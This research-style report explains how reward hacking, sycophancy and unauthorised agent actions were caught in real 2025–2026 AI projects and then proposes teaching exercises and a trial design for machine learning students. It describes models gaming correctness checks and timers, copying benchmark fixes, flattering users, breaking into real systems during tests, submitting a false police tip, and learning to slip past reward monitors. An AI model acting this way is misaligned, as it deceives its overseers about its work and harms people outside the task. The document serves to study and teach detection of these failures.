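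Booth and colleagues' results also suggest an exercise. Students could write a reward for the hungry agent, predict what the agent will do and add up the points for a long trip before training it. Many would probably discover that their agent had no reason to eat. The exercise would fit either kind of course, but none of these studies tested whether it helps students write better rewards.

Teaching may help more with false cues, because none of these tools reliably finds a cue that nobody suspects. An engineer who has learned to ask where her X-rays came from can request images from another hospital and check whether the model is less accurate on them.

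## Who caught alignment failures in real projects, and how?

Outsiders caught some of the best-documented failures of 2025 and 2026, while developers found others in their own records, sometimes months late. In most of these cases, anyone looking in the right place could have seen a sign of the problem. Usually nobody was looking, no test measured the fault, or a good score outweighed the concerns of people who sensed it.

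Nobody can calculate a detection rate from published cases, because companies can publish only the failures that somebody caught. None of the accounts describes how the engineers had learned about safety, so they can't show whether either kind of teaching would have made a difference. Most accounts come from the organisations involved, which have reasons to play down their mistakes. But they do show what the warning signs look like in real projects and how long people take to act on them.

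### Scores that looked too good

In February 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, presented an AI system that writes CUDA kernels, which are small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. An outside reader who goes by main_horse tested the kernels and found that the system had cheated. In a statement on 22 February, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked main_horse and acknowledged that the system had sometimes used a memory exploit to avoid the check for correct answers. Outside analysts could not verify the claimed speed-ups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

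*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes changes to a benchmark for such programs and lists a common trick of this kind. The kernel does nothing, but it passes because the evaluation code reads its "output" from memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation. Doing nothing takes almost no time, so the kernel also appears to be much faster.

That speed-up was the visible sign of a problem. If a calculation has to read 8 gigabytes of data from memory and the chip can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, the calculation needs at least 4 milliseconds. A kernel that seems to finish in 0.1 milliseconds can't have done the work. The Stanford lab now offers a guideline for checking whether a claimed speed makes sense.

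Sakana's engineers could see the same speed-ups as main_horse. They probably missed the problem because their evaluation seemed to confirm a result they wanted, although they may also not have known about this trick. An outsider who reads that a program is 100 times faster has reason to be suspicious and little to lose by checking.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, searches for cheating by looking at suspicious scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on tests of programming and AI research. In one test, o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and switched off a step that the timer relied on. METR had tried its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make them hard to cheat on, but the tasks still had loopholes.

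METR's staff read the runs with unusually high scores. In the three groups of tasks where this exposed cheating, they then read every run and found many more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not raised the score. On another set of tasks, many runs were scored only as pass or fail, so a successful cheat got the same score as an honest pass. For that set, METR had a second model read the runs and flag suspicious ones. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed every flagged run.

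METR compared the two methods on a set of runs by an older model. Checking high scores revealed three real cases of cheating, and the monitor revealed four. Two cases were in both groups, so the methods found five in total.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed. The monitor caught two of the three cases that high scores exposed. If it catches two-thirds of all cases, its four finds imply a total of six (4 ÷ 2/3), one more than the five that the two methods found together. The numbers are tiny, and the estimate assumes that a case missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. Both methods could easily miss a subtle cheat with an ordinary score, so the true total may be higher.

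METR's reviewers could easily recognise cheating when the model described its own strategy. Other cases were harder because reviewers had to know the task and read the code carefully. An engineer who could define reward hacking but knew little about graphics chips might mistake o3's kernel for a clever optimisation.

A loophole can stay open in some places even after people know about it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, asks AI agents to fix bugs that people have already fixed in real software projects. In 2025, researchers found that agents could look up the later fix in a project's stored history. Cursor, which makes a code editor, later used an automated auditor to examine runs on coding benchmarks. It found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had copied the fix from the public web in 57% of the runs and taken it from the stored history in 9%, which the test results alone would not have shown.

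Passing tests can be misleading even when the AI hasn't cheated. METR (2026) paid maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and found that the maintainers would not merge many of the fixes. The maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes, which helps show whether they rejected AI fixes because the code was poor or because they were strict.

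### A warning that no test confirmed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, even though some people at the company had sensed a problem before launch. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this change and several others together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the ratings had a similar weakness to the customer assistant's "resolved" button.

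Automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model, and some of them felt that this one was "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, it had only a vague impression to weigh against the encouraging results, and it released the update.

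The update started reaching users on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that the update had a fault, which its testers had partly noticed before launch. On Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company had researchers working on related problems. But if a tester had said "this model agrees with people too readily", colleagues would have had something to measure, which "slightly off" did not give them. Teaching might help people name what they notice, although we can't tell from OpenAI's account whether it would have done so here.

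The testers also lacked the authority to stop the launch. OpenAI has since promised to hold back updates over behaviour problems, even when the numbers look good. How well this works will depend partly on how often testers raise false alarms. If they feel uneasy about one good update in three, the company will either delay many good updates or learn to ignore its testers. OpenAI gives no figure for how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates.

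### Odd notes during training

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, caught a case of misgeneralization during training. In February 2026 it was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, and some of the tasks mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model began to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The model was relying on an assumption that no longer held. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

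Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks, so the people responsible had enough authority to throw away expensive work. The score alone probably wouldn't have revealed the notes, because a message to an imaginary reviewer needn't make the code worse. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an automated monitor noticed them first.

The company did not detect reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. The monitoring tools it has built since then may explain the faster detection, but strange notes may also be easier to spot than a hack that looks like a correct solution.

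Overlooking a gamed reward, or catching it late, may do much more harm than wasting one training run, because a model that learns to cheat in training may go on to behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments (tasks together with their rewards) in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models all behaved less badly.

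### Actions that nobody was watching

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own transcripts for similar problems. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no connection.

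The search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

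The evidence was already in the test transcripts, but Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of them, and only after the tests were over. Even a diligent engineer could not have read them all, because 141,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 11,750 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Someone had to ask whether any test had reached the internet, and nobody did until another company's failure prompted the question. Similarly, many of the code reviewers in the earlier experiments found a flaw only after someone told them to look for one.

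The UK government's AI Security Institute caught Claude Mythos 5 misbehaving in its own tests, where the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These figures don't measure how much of the misbehaviour the institute caught, because nobody knows whether it missed any.

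Anthropic also found a much smaller incident. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form pretending to have information about a case. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

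Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

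Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting the tip form as one of four kinds of unintended action. Another is bypassing a restriction to get data that required a fee. The company considers the real-world impact minimal, but the tip might have wasted detectives' time if the site hadn't marked it as spam.

Specialist knowledge would not have been enough to close this oversight gap. Everyone who writes instructions for a web agent knows that websites have forms, but it is hard to think of every harmful thing an agent could do with one, and a list of forbidden actions will nearly always leave something out. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

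### What got in the way?

| Main obstacle | Case | Visible sign | Who caught it | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Sakana's kernels | Implausible speed-ups | An outside reader | Days |
| Attention | Break-ins during Claude's tests | Real web addresses in transcripts | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About seven months for the fourth incident |
| Authority | Sycophantic GPT-4o | Testers' unease | Some testers in part, then OpenAI | About three days after launch |
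| Knowledge | o3's cheating | Very high scores and odd code | METR | Found during testing |
| Missing tools | False police tip | The form in the model's transcript | Anthropic | Up to 81 days |
| None serious | Notes to an imaginary reviewer | Odd comments in code | Anthropic | About three days of training |

This classification is a judgement, because most cases had more than one obstacle. OpenAI had neither a test for sycophancy nor a rule that let testers stop a launch. Anthropic had no live monitoring of its partner's tests, so the break-ins could also be classified under missing tools.

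Lack of knowledge is the main obstacle in only one row of the table, but the table probably understates its importance. A later search can still expose a failure in a transcript nobody read, but if an engineer reads the transcript and mistakes cheating for good work, the company may never learn that it has a failure to publish. These organisations also employ many specialists, so lack of knowledge may be a more common reason for missing faults at companies with less experienced staff.

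Sakana's outside reader and METR had no stake in the scores they were checking, so they probably found the scores easier to doubt. But outsiders can examine only what a company publishes or shares, and no outsider could have seen the notes to a reviewer during training. METR and OpenAI piloted a possible compromise. METR built an automated check for reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then showed METR the 15 most suspicious results and 10 random others. METR confirmed that the flagged results contained such reasoning, without seeing the rest of o3's private reasoning.

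### When AI writes most of the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so engineers spend more time reviewing its work and supervising agents. The engineer responsible for the customer assistant may have only approved an agent's proposed change to its reward, along with twenty other changes that day, without writing any of the reward herself.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). Ten months later, developers were producing about twice as many pull requests, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written.

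| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but reviewers had far more code to cover, and the typical change was also longer.

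Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes after the switch, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more fixes soon afterwards. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs but much less so about reward hacking, because developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and a gamed reward breaks nothing and raises the score. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss many defects. They studied only one company, and its enthusiasm for AI makes it unrepresentative of the average firm.

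Reviewers seem to be giving open-source AI research code less attention too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. The share of changes that people reviewed was lower for AI-written code, by a median of about 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", a group whose work showed heavy use of AI agents, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

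Interviews help explain these figures. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads and warns that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some firms see human review as the bottleneck. StrongDM, for example, tells its agents that people must not review the code at all. That may work for software whose tests define success well, but when a reward is faulty, the measure of success is itself wrong.

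### Deciding what to do with a flag

Automated monitors can process far more than people can read, but people still have to choose what the monitors look for and decide what to do about what they flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and problems began to accumulate. In April the company froze changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back into use only after fixing them.

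Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitor's correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary.

Reviewers should be slower to dismiss flags when faults are more common. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of faulty environments and 5% of sound ones. If 10 of 1,000 environments are faulty, it will raise 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so a reviewer who dismisses a flag will usually be right. If 100 are faulty, it will raise 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its flags will be correct. A reviewer who got used to false alarms when faults were rare could easily dismiss too many flags if a company started rushing to produce environments and faults became more common.

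Engineers also have to notice what the monitors don't cover. Anthropic had built extensive monitoring for its training runs and internal coding agents, but said it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. Even a perfect monitor on the training runs might not have exposed any of the four break-ins.

A lack of flags doesn't prove good behaviour either. METR warns that if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and closing them, instead of punishing the model. If obvious reward hacking stopped appearing, METR would want to check more carefully whether it had gone away. An engineer whose monitor has flagged nothing for a month would still need to read some of the transcripts, much like one whose score has been rising for three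 days.

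## What should machine learning training include, and how could it be tested?

Machine learning students could learn the main kinds of alignment failure in a short separate course, then practise finding them in their technical courses. Nobody has tested this whole plan, but indirect evidence makes it a reasonable guess. The separate course would teach students what each failure looks like, which they need to know before they can recognise it. But many people in the earlier experiments had that knowledge and didn't use it. Practice during ordinary technical work should help more with this problem than a separate course would.

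### A teaching plan

In the table, "supported" means that a study found that people did better on a comparable task. "Plausible" means that indirect evidence suggests a benefit, and "untested" means that there are arguments for a benefit but no evidence.

| Element | Where it fits | Rating | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names and examples of common failures | Short separate course | Plausible | Many code reviewers missed an unfamiliar flaw even after a warning |
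| Predicting how a reward could be gamed | Reinforcement learning | Plausible | Experts rarely added up the points, and many of their rewards failed |
| Reading raw outputs when a score jumps | Any course that trains models | Plausible | This has exposed real cheating, but nobody has tested teaching it |
| Testing under changed conditions | Statistics and machine learning | Plausible | Well-chosen test situations helped experts write better rewards |
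| Listing what no check would see | Project courses | Untested | Real incidents show the need, but no study has tried the exercise |
| Practice with feedback | All the exercises | Supported | It improved later decisions and debugging in small studies |
| A reminder at the moment of review | Projects and work | Supported | Code reviewers found far more flaws when told to look |

The concepts need not take long to teach. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM alignment team* fits its talks and exercises into 75 minutes (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In one exercise from Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook*, people sort failures by asking whether the training data was wrong and whether the system was competently pursuing some goal. In one example, a robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the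 red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of lifting it. This is reward hacking, not misgeneralization, because the training signal was wrong and the robot pursued it competently.

The same material can suit a separate safety course or a regular machine learning course. MIT's *Week 2*, which belongs to a separate course, and a University of Illinois lecture on reinforcement learning both refer students to a DeepMind essay on reward hacking. But a quiz or an essay presents every example as a failure, so students also need exercises where they have to work out whether anything is wrong.

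Before training an agent, students could write down ways it might earn its reward without doing the task, and add up the points each trick would earn. The dishwashing game that Mediavilla Southwood and colleagues ran would make a good warm-up. Since most players thought only of hiding the dirt, the lecturer should also ask for a different kind of trick, such as creating extra work or tampering with a sensor.

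Students will probably learn more by writing these predictions than by reading someone else's. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, randomly assigned students in a required programming course to four lessons on asking AI for explanations instead of answers. Scores rose by 8 percentage points among students who read a two-sentence reminder and by 51 among those who wrote requests and got automated feedback. The gains persisted six weeks later. However, the test told students to write this kind of request, so it didn't measure whether they would do so unprompted. No group did better than another on the final exam.

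When a score jumps, students should read a sample of outputs before accepting it. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), practitioners working on software that interprets a car's surroundings commonly treated "too good to be true" results as an early sign of leaked test data. A lecturer can build this sign into a dataset by flipping a known share of the labels at random, a method from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which tested AI systems that carry out research. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a model that has learned the task perfectly will score 80%. A student who reports 93% has almost certainly let information from the test set into training, and could work that out without a hint.

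To show how a trained agent can fail when conditions change, a lecturer could use an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Students could train a similar agent, decide what to change and predict the result before running the test. Students can build such an example themselves. A participant in a BlueDot Impact course rebuilt one as a mini-project, described in *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024).

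It is harder to teach students to list what no check would detect, because they have no score to investigate. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) quotes an engineer who said that nothing would have exposed one bug "besides someone just curiously reading the code". Students could list every action a system can take and note who or what would record each one. For the customer assistant, they might find that nobody logs refunds. They may list only the gaps they already know about, so it would help to swap lists with another team.

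### Planted faults in programming courses

Programming lecturers already plant faults in exercises, though they usually tell students to expect them. In *Context-Specific Instruction*, Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025) had 44 students look for planted errors in working programs over eight weeks. Before each test, students practised on another program and then learned where its error was. One group practised without instructions, another with general advice, a third with detailed steps, and the last with steps that referred to the program's own files and functions.

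After one session, 80% of the last group found the error in a new program without any instructions, compared with 20% to 44% of the other groups. That group did equally well after a three-week break. Concrete guidance about real code worked better than general advice, which gives some support to embedding. But each group had only 11 students, so the last group's true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. The students also knew that every program contained exactly one error.

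Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, planted faults on a much larger scale. In an introductory course at the University of Auckland, 917 students asked an AI model to write short programs. When the model got a program right, the platform usually inserted a small error, such as counting each item twice, and checked that the altered program still ran but failed its tests. Students who met a planted error first and chose to edit the code fixed it 92% of the time. But the instructions had warned them to expect mistakes, and the platform showed them when a test had failed, so they were practising repair more than detection. The study also had no group without planted errors, so it shows that a lecturer can plant errors in a large class, but not how much students learn from them.

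Lecturers probably don't need to plant a different fault in each student's work. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026), students who saw security flaws inserted into their own projects rated their ability to recognise such flaws slightly higher than a comparison group rated theirs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### One assignment from start to finish

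The following assignment would fit an ordinary course on training language models. The scores are invented, and nobody has tried it.

A team has trained a small model to write programs and saved four versions of it. Students write 300 words recommending one version for release. They receive a chart of the scores, the code that calculates them, the training log and 50 sample programs from each version. The instructions don't mention faults.

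The scoring code runs each program against a set of tests and counts a pass unless a test reports an error, so a program that quits before the tests begin passes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses this and other loopholes in 103 coding problems for training models to cheat, along with a patched version for comparison. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a larger library, with about 750 problems and 26 kinds of exploit. It also has a secure checker, so a lecturer can estimate how much a model cheats from the gap between its scores on the faulty and secure checkers.

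Half the students, chosen at random, get a faulty package in which version 4 has learned to quit early. The rest get a sound package, in which the scoring code has no loophole and version 4 really is better because the team corrected a setting that had been cutting long programs short.

| Saved version | Score students see | True score, faulty package | True score, sound package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
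| 1 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 47% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 91% | 41% | 88% |

Students should recommend version 3 in the faulty package and version 4 in the sound one. The small gaps elsewhere are realistic, because EleutherAI found that weak tests also pass some buggy programs that were honest attempts.

Students can find the fault by reading only a few programs. In the faulty package, about 50 of every 91 passing programs from version 4 are cheats, so a student who reads five of the passing programs at random has a 98% chance of seeing at least one cheat.

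The lecturer should prepare the sample programs in advance, since models don't reliably cheat on demand. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for hacks. It would also be wise to check that each planted fault works, as the Auckland platform does.

After students submit their recommendations, the lecturer reveals both packages. Everyone then works on the faulty one. They correct the scoring code, design a test under new conditions, and list behaviour that the team's checks would not record.

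| What earns marks | Marks |
| --- | --- |
| The correct verdict on version 4, whether it is faulty or sound | 4 |
| A program or log entry that supports the verdict | 3 |
| A sensible next step, and who should approve it | 3 |
| A corrected scoring rule, and a trick it might still miss | 4 |
| A test under changed conditions, with a prediction | 3 |
| Two things that no existing check would record | 3 |

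A student who always rejects or always accepts a surprising score will get the verdict right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Most other assignments in the course should contain no planted fault, or students will learn that a jump in the score is always a trap. A lecturer who thinks it unfair to mark students on a fault nobody mentioned could record the verdict without giving marks for it.

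### Why false alarms must count

Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 training runs have a fault. A reviewer who catches 60% of them finds 12. If she also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 runs, she raises 98 false alarms, and only about one in nine of her 110 flags is correct.

If training only made her more suspicious, she might wrongly flag 20% of the sound runs instead. In the standard model of detection, which assumes that the signs of a fault follow bell curves, her hit rate would rise to about 76% even though she was no better at telling faulty runs from sound ones. She would catch three more faults and raise 98 more false alarms. A study that counted only hits would report a gain of 16 percentage points.

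Research on misinformation has run into this problem. In the game *Bad News*, players learn how misinformation works by spreading it, and early evaluations found that they trusted false headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of this research. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general without getting better at telling true from false. One exception was a study in India that used one set of headlines before the game and another after. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 people but varied which set came first, and the benefit disappeared. The second set may have been easier, which is a good reason to vary the order of the packages in any test of safety teaching.

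Faults are also easier to miss when they are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Twenty faults in 1,000 runs is the same 2% rate. Many airports therefore project fictional weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

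A company could do something similar with training runs. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers added trials with known targets, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But the benefit was greatest for the kind of target the researchers planted most often, so a company that planted only reward hacks might do little to help its engineers notice misgeneralization.

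### The missing trial

A trial of safety teaching would randomly assign whole classes to one of four groups. Each group would get the same amount of extra teaching, say eight hours, because differences in teaching time made the Georgia Tech comparison hard to interpret.

| Group | What the eight hours contain |
| --- | --- |
| Separate | A short course on alignment failures |
| Embedded | Two hours of exercises in each of four technical courses |
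| Both | Four hours of the separate course and four of exercises |
| Checklist | Eight hours of ordinary technical practice, with a one-page checklist to keep |

The checklist group would show whether people need the teaching or mainly a reminder, as *Content, Nudges and Incentives* concluded about phishing.

Several months later, as part of a placement, a final project or a job, each participant would review nine sound training runs and one with a planted fault. Every group should see the same mixture of faults, because how hard a fault is to spot could affect the results more than the teaching does, as it did in the phishing tests that Ho and colleagues analysed.

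Researchers would record whether each participant identified the fault, how many sound runs they wrongly flagged, and whether they reported the fault to a supervisor before anyone approved the run. They should measure reporting separately from detection because teaching may affect the two differently. *Does Phishing Training Work?* describes a randomised trial with about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology company, in which interactive training increased reports of suspicious emails by 37% compared with the control group. After the review, an interviewer could ask what participants had noticed but not reported. Researchers would need to count these answers separately, since the question itself prompts participants to mention problems.

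Because the planted faults would come without warning, participants could agree at the start that researchers may study their later work, without learning when or how. This might make everyone slightly more careful, but it would affect all four groups alike. The faulty run should exist only in an isolated copy so that nobody can release it by accident. The people who score the reviews shouldn't know which group each participant was in.

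### How many people would it need?

Suppose that 30% of one group would catch the fault and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 45% in another. They choose 80% power, which means that they would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. They also choose a 5% significance level, so that if the teaching made no difference, chance alone would produce a significant result one time in twenty. The number of people per group is then:

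(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much individual results vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect.

This formula assumes that participants are independent, but classmates share a lecturer and talk to each other. A within-class correlation of 0.05 is a modest allowance for this. With classes of 20, that correlation multiplies the number of people needed by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group would therefore need about 310 people, or 16 classes, so four groups would need 64 classes and 1,280 people.

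That is enough for a single planned comparison. Four groups form six possible pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would create six opportunities for a significant result to occur by chance. If the researchers divided the 5% equally among the six comparisons, they would need about 24 classes per group.

People will also drop out. Xiao and colleagues randomised 1,024 students but could analyse only 431 (42%), because many missed the first survey, withheld consent or skipped the optional final test. If the same share remained here, each class of 20 would end with eight or nine people, and even the single comparison would need about 26 classes per group. Making the final review a normal part of the course or job would greatly reduce dropout.

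A rise of 15 percentage points is also optimistic for a comparison between two kinds of teaching. If 40% of people with separate teaching and 45% of people with embedded teaching caught the fault, the trial would need nearly 150 classes per group to detect the difference, which is more than any single university could run. A more realistic first trial would compare embedded teaching with the checklist in 32 classes, and its results would help decide whether a larger trial is worth the money.

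### Objections to the plan

Technical courses are already crowded, so adding eight hours of safety exercises would mean cutting eight hours of other material. Lecturers could cut less if they changed exercises they already use. Most machine learning courses have students compare trained models, so the sample assignment could replace one of those comparisons and still teach students how to evaluate a model, but it would take longer to prepare and mark.

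A separate course takes much more work, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching assistant. The course depended on staff willing to spend a lot of time on it, and paid up to about $50 per group for small projects and $500 for each final project, though most students used much less. After 274 people filled out an interest form, the staff chose students based partly on a first homework assignment. The teaching assistant thought the course would not have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and cared less about grades. A required course couldn't count on all its students being like this.

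Lecturers without safety expertise may teach the material badly, and the pooled studies found larger effects for expert teachers. The Harvard teaching assistant recommends assignments that are hard to do but easy to verify, which would help these lecturers. In the sample assignment, the secure checker supplies the correct verdict, so the lecturer doesn't have to decide whether a program cheats, but would still have to judge students' new scoring rules and answer their questions. One specialist could write packages for several universities and train the people who use them.

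Exercises will become outdated as models develop new behaviors, and students will pass the answers on to the next class. AI can write replacements. In *BugSpotter* (2024), researchers gave 741 programming students a mix of exercises written by a language model and by an instructor. The researchers first selected the model's exercises for quality, so the process still took some expert time.

Students can also ask an AI agent to inspect the package. A student who asks the agent to check whether the score is genuine has done the important part, even if the agent then finds the fault. But if the agent reports the fault without being asked to check the score, the exercise measures the agent's ability instead of the student's. Both the assignment and the trial should therefore record what students asked.

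The strongest objection is that the money would be better spent on automated checks, which is probably true for faults that software can describe exactly. *LeakageDetector 2.0* looks for three known kinds of data leakage, including overlap between the training and test data, and no lecture will make an engineer as consistent. *SimHack* (2026) is about predicting, before model training starts, when detectable reward hacking will begin. If a check for a particular fault takes 200 hours to build, a company should build it before using 800 hours to train 100 engineers to find the same fault.

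But automated checks can also fail. In *Steering RL Training*, monitors reduced reward hacking, but the model sometimes learned to exploit their flaws. Penalties based on less accurate monitors also made the model worse at coding. Someone has to notice these problems, and nobody can write a check for a fault they haven't thought of. To show what teaching adds for a company that already uses automated checks, the trial could run the same checks in all four groups and plant only faults that those checks miss.
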